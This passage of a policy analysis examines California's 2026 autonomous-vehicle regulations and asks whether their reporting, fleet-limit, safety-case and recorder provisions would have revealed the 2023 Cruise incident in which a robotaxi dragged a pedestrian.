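California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. In its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), the DMV had listed section 227.48 among those it meant to amend, and in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) it announces that the rules expand collision reporting. To address the failure in the Cruise case, the duty to report should above all cover cars in public service and everything a car does until it comes to rest.

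Another change lets the DMV restrict the size of a company's fleet, or where, how fast and in what weather its cars may drive, instead of suspending its permit. This power would have been useful in August 2023, when the DMV wanted fewer Cruise cars on the streets. It would probably have made less difference in October, because a limit on fleet size makes sense when a regulator trusts what a company tells it about the remaining cars, and the DMV no longer trusted Cruise.

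The new rules also make companies expand in steps. They must test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to deploy, and ordinary cars must drive 50,000 miles at each testing stage. Companies must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe. Cruise would have easily met the mileage requirement, since it had driven more than five million miles before the crash. A safety case might have helped more if a reviewer had asked what the car would do after hitting someone it could no longer see.

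Other provisions address San Francisco's older complaints about robotaxis obstructing rescue work. Emergency officials can order robotaxis out of an area, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes. Since 1 July 2026, police have also been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The company then has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). These powers are useful, but the DMV would not have learned about the dragging through them.

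Two requirements in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* are more relevant, but they would not have ensured that the DMV learned of the dragging. A company applying for a deployment permit must submit the crash reports it sent to NHTSA in the previous year. Cruise's first two reports on this crash omitted the dragging, so copies of them would have misled the DMV as well. Each car must also carry a recorder that stores sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, but the crucial evidence here came from the seven seconds after the car first stopped. Cruise's cameras captured those seconds anyway, and the DMV would not have needed a briefing if Cruise had been required to send it the complete recording on the first day.
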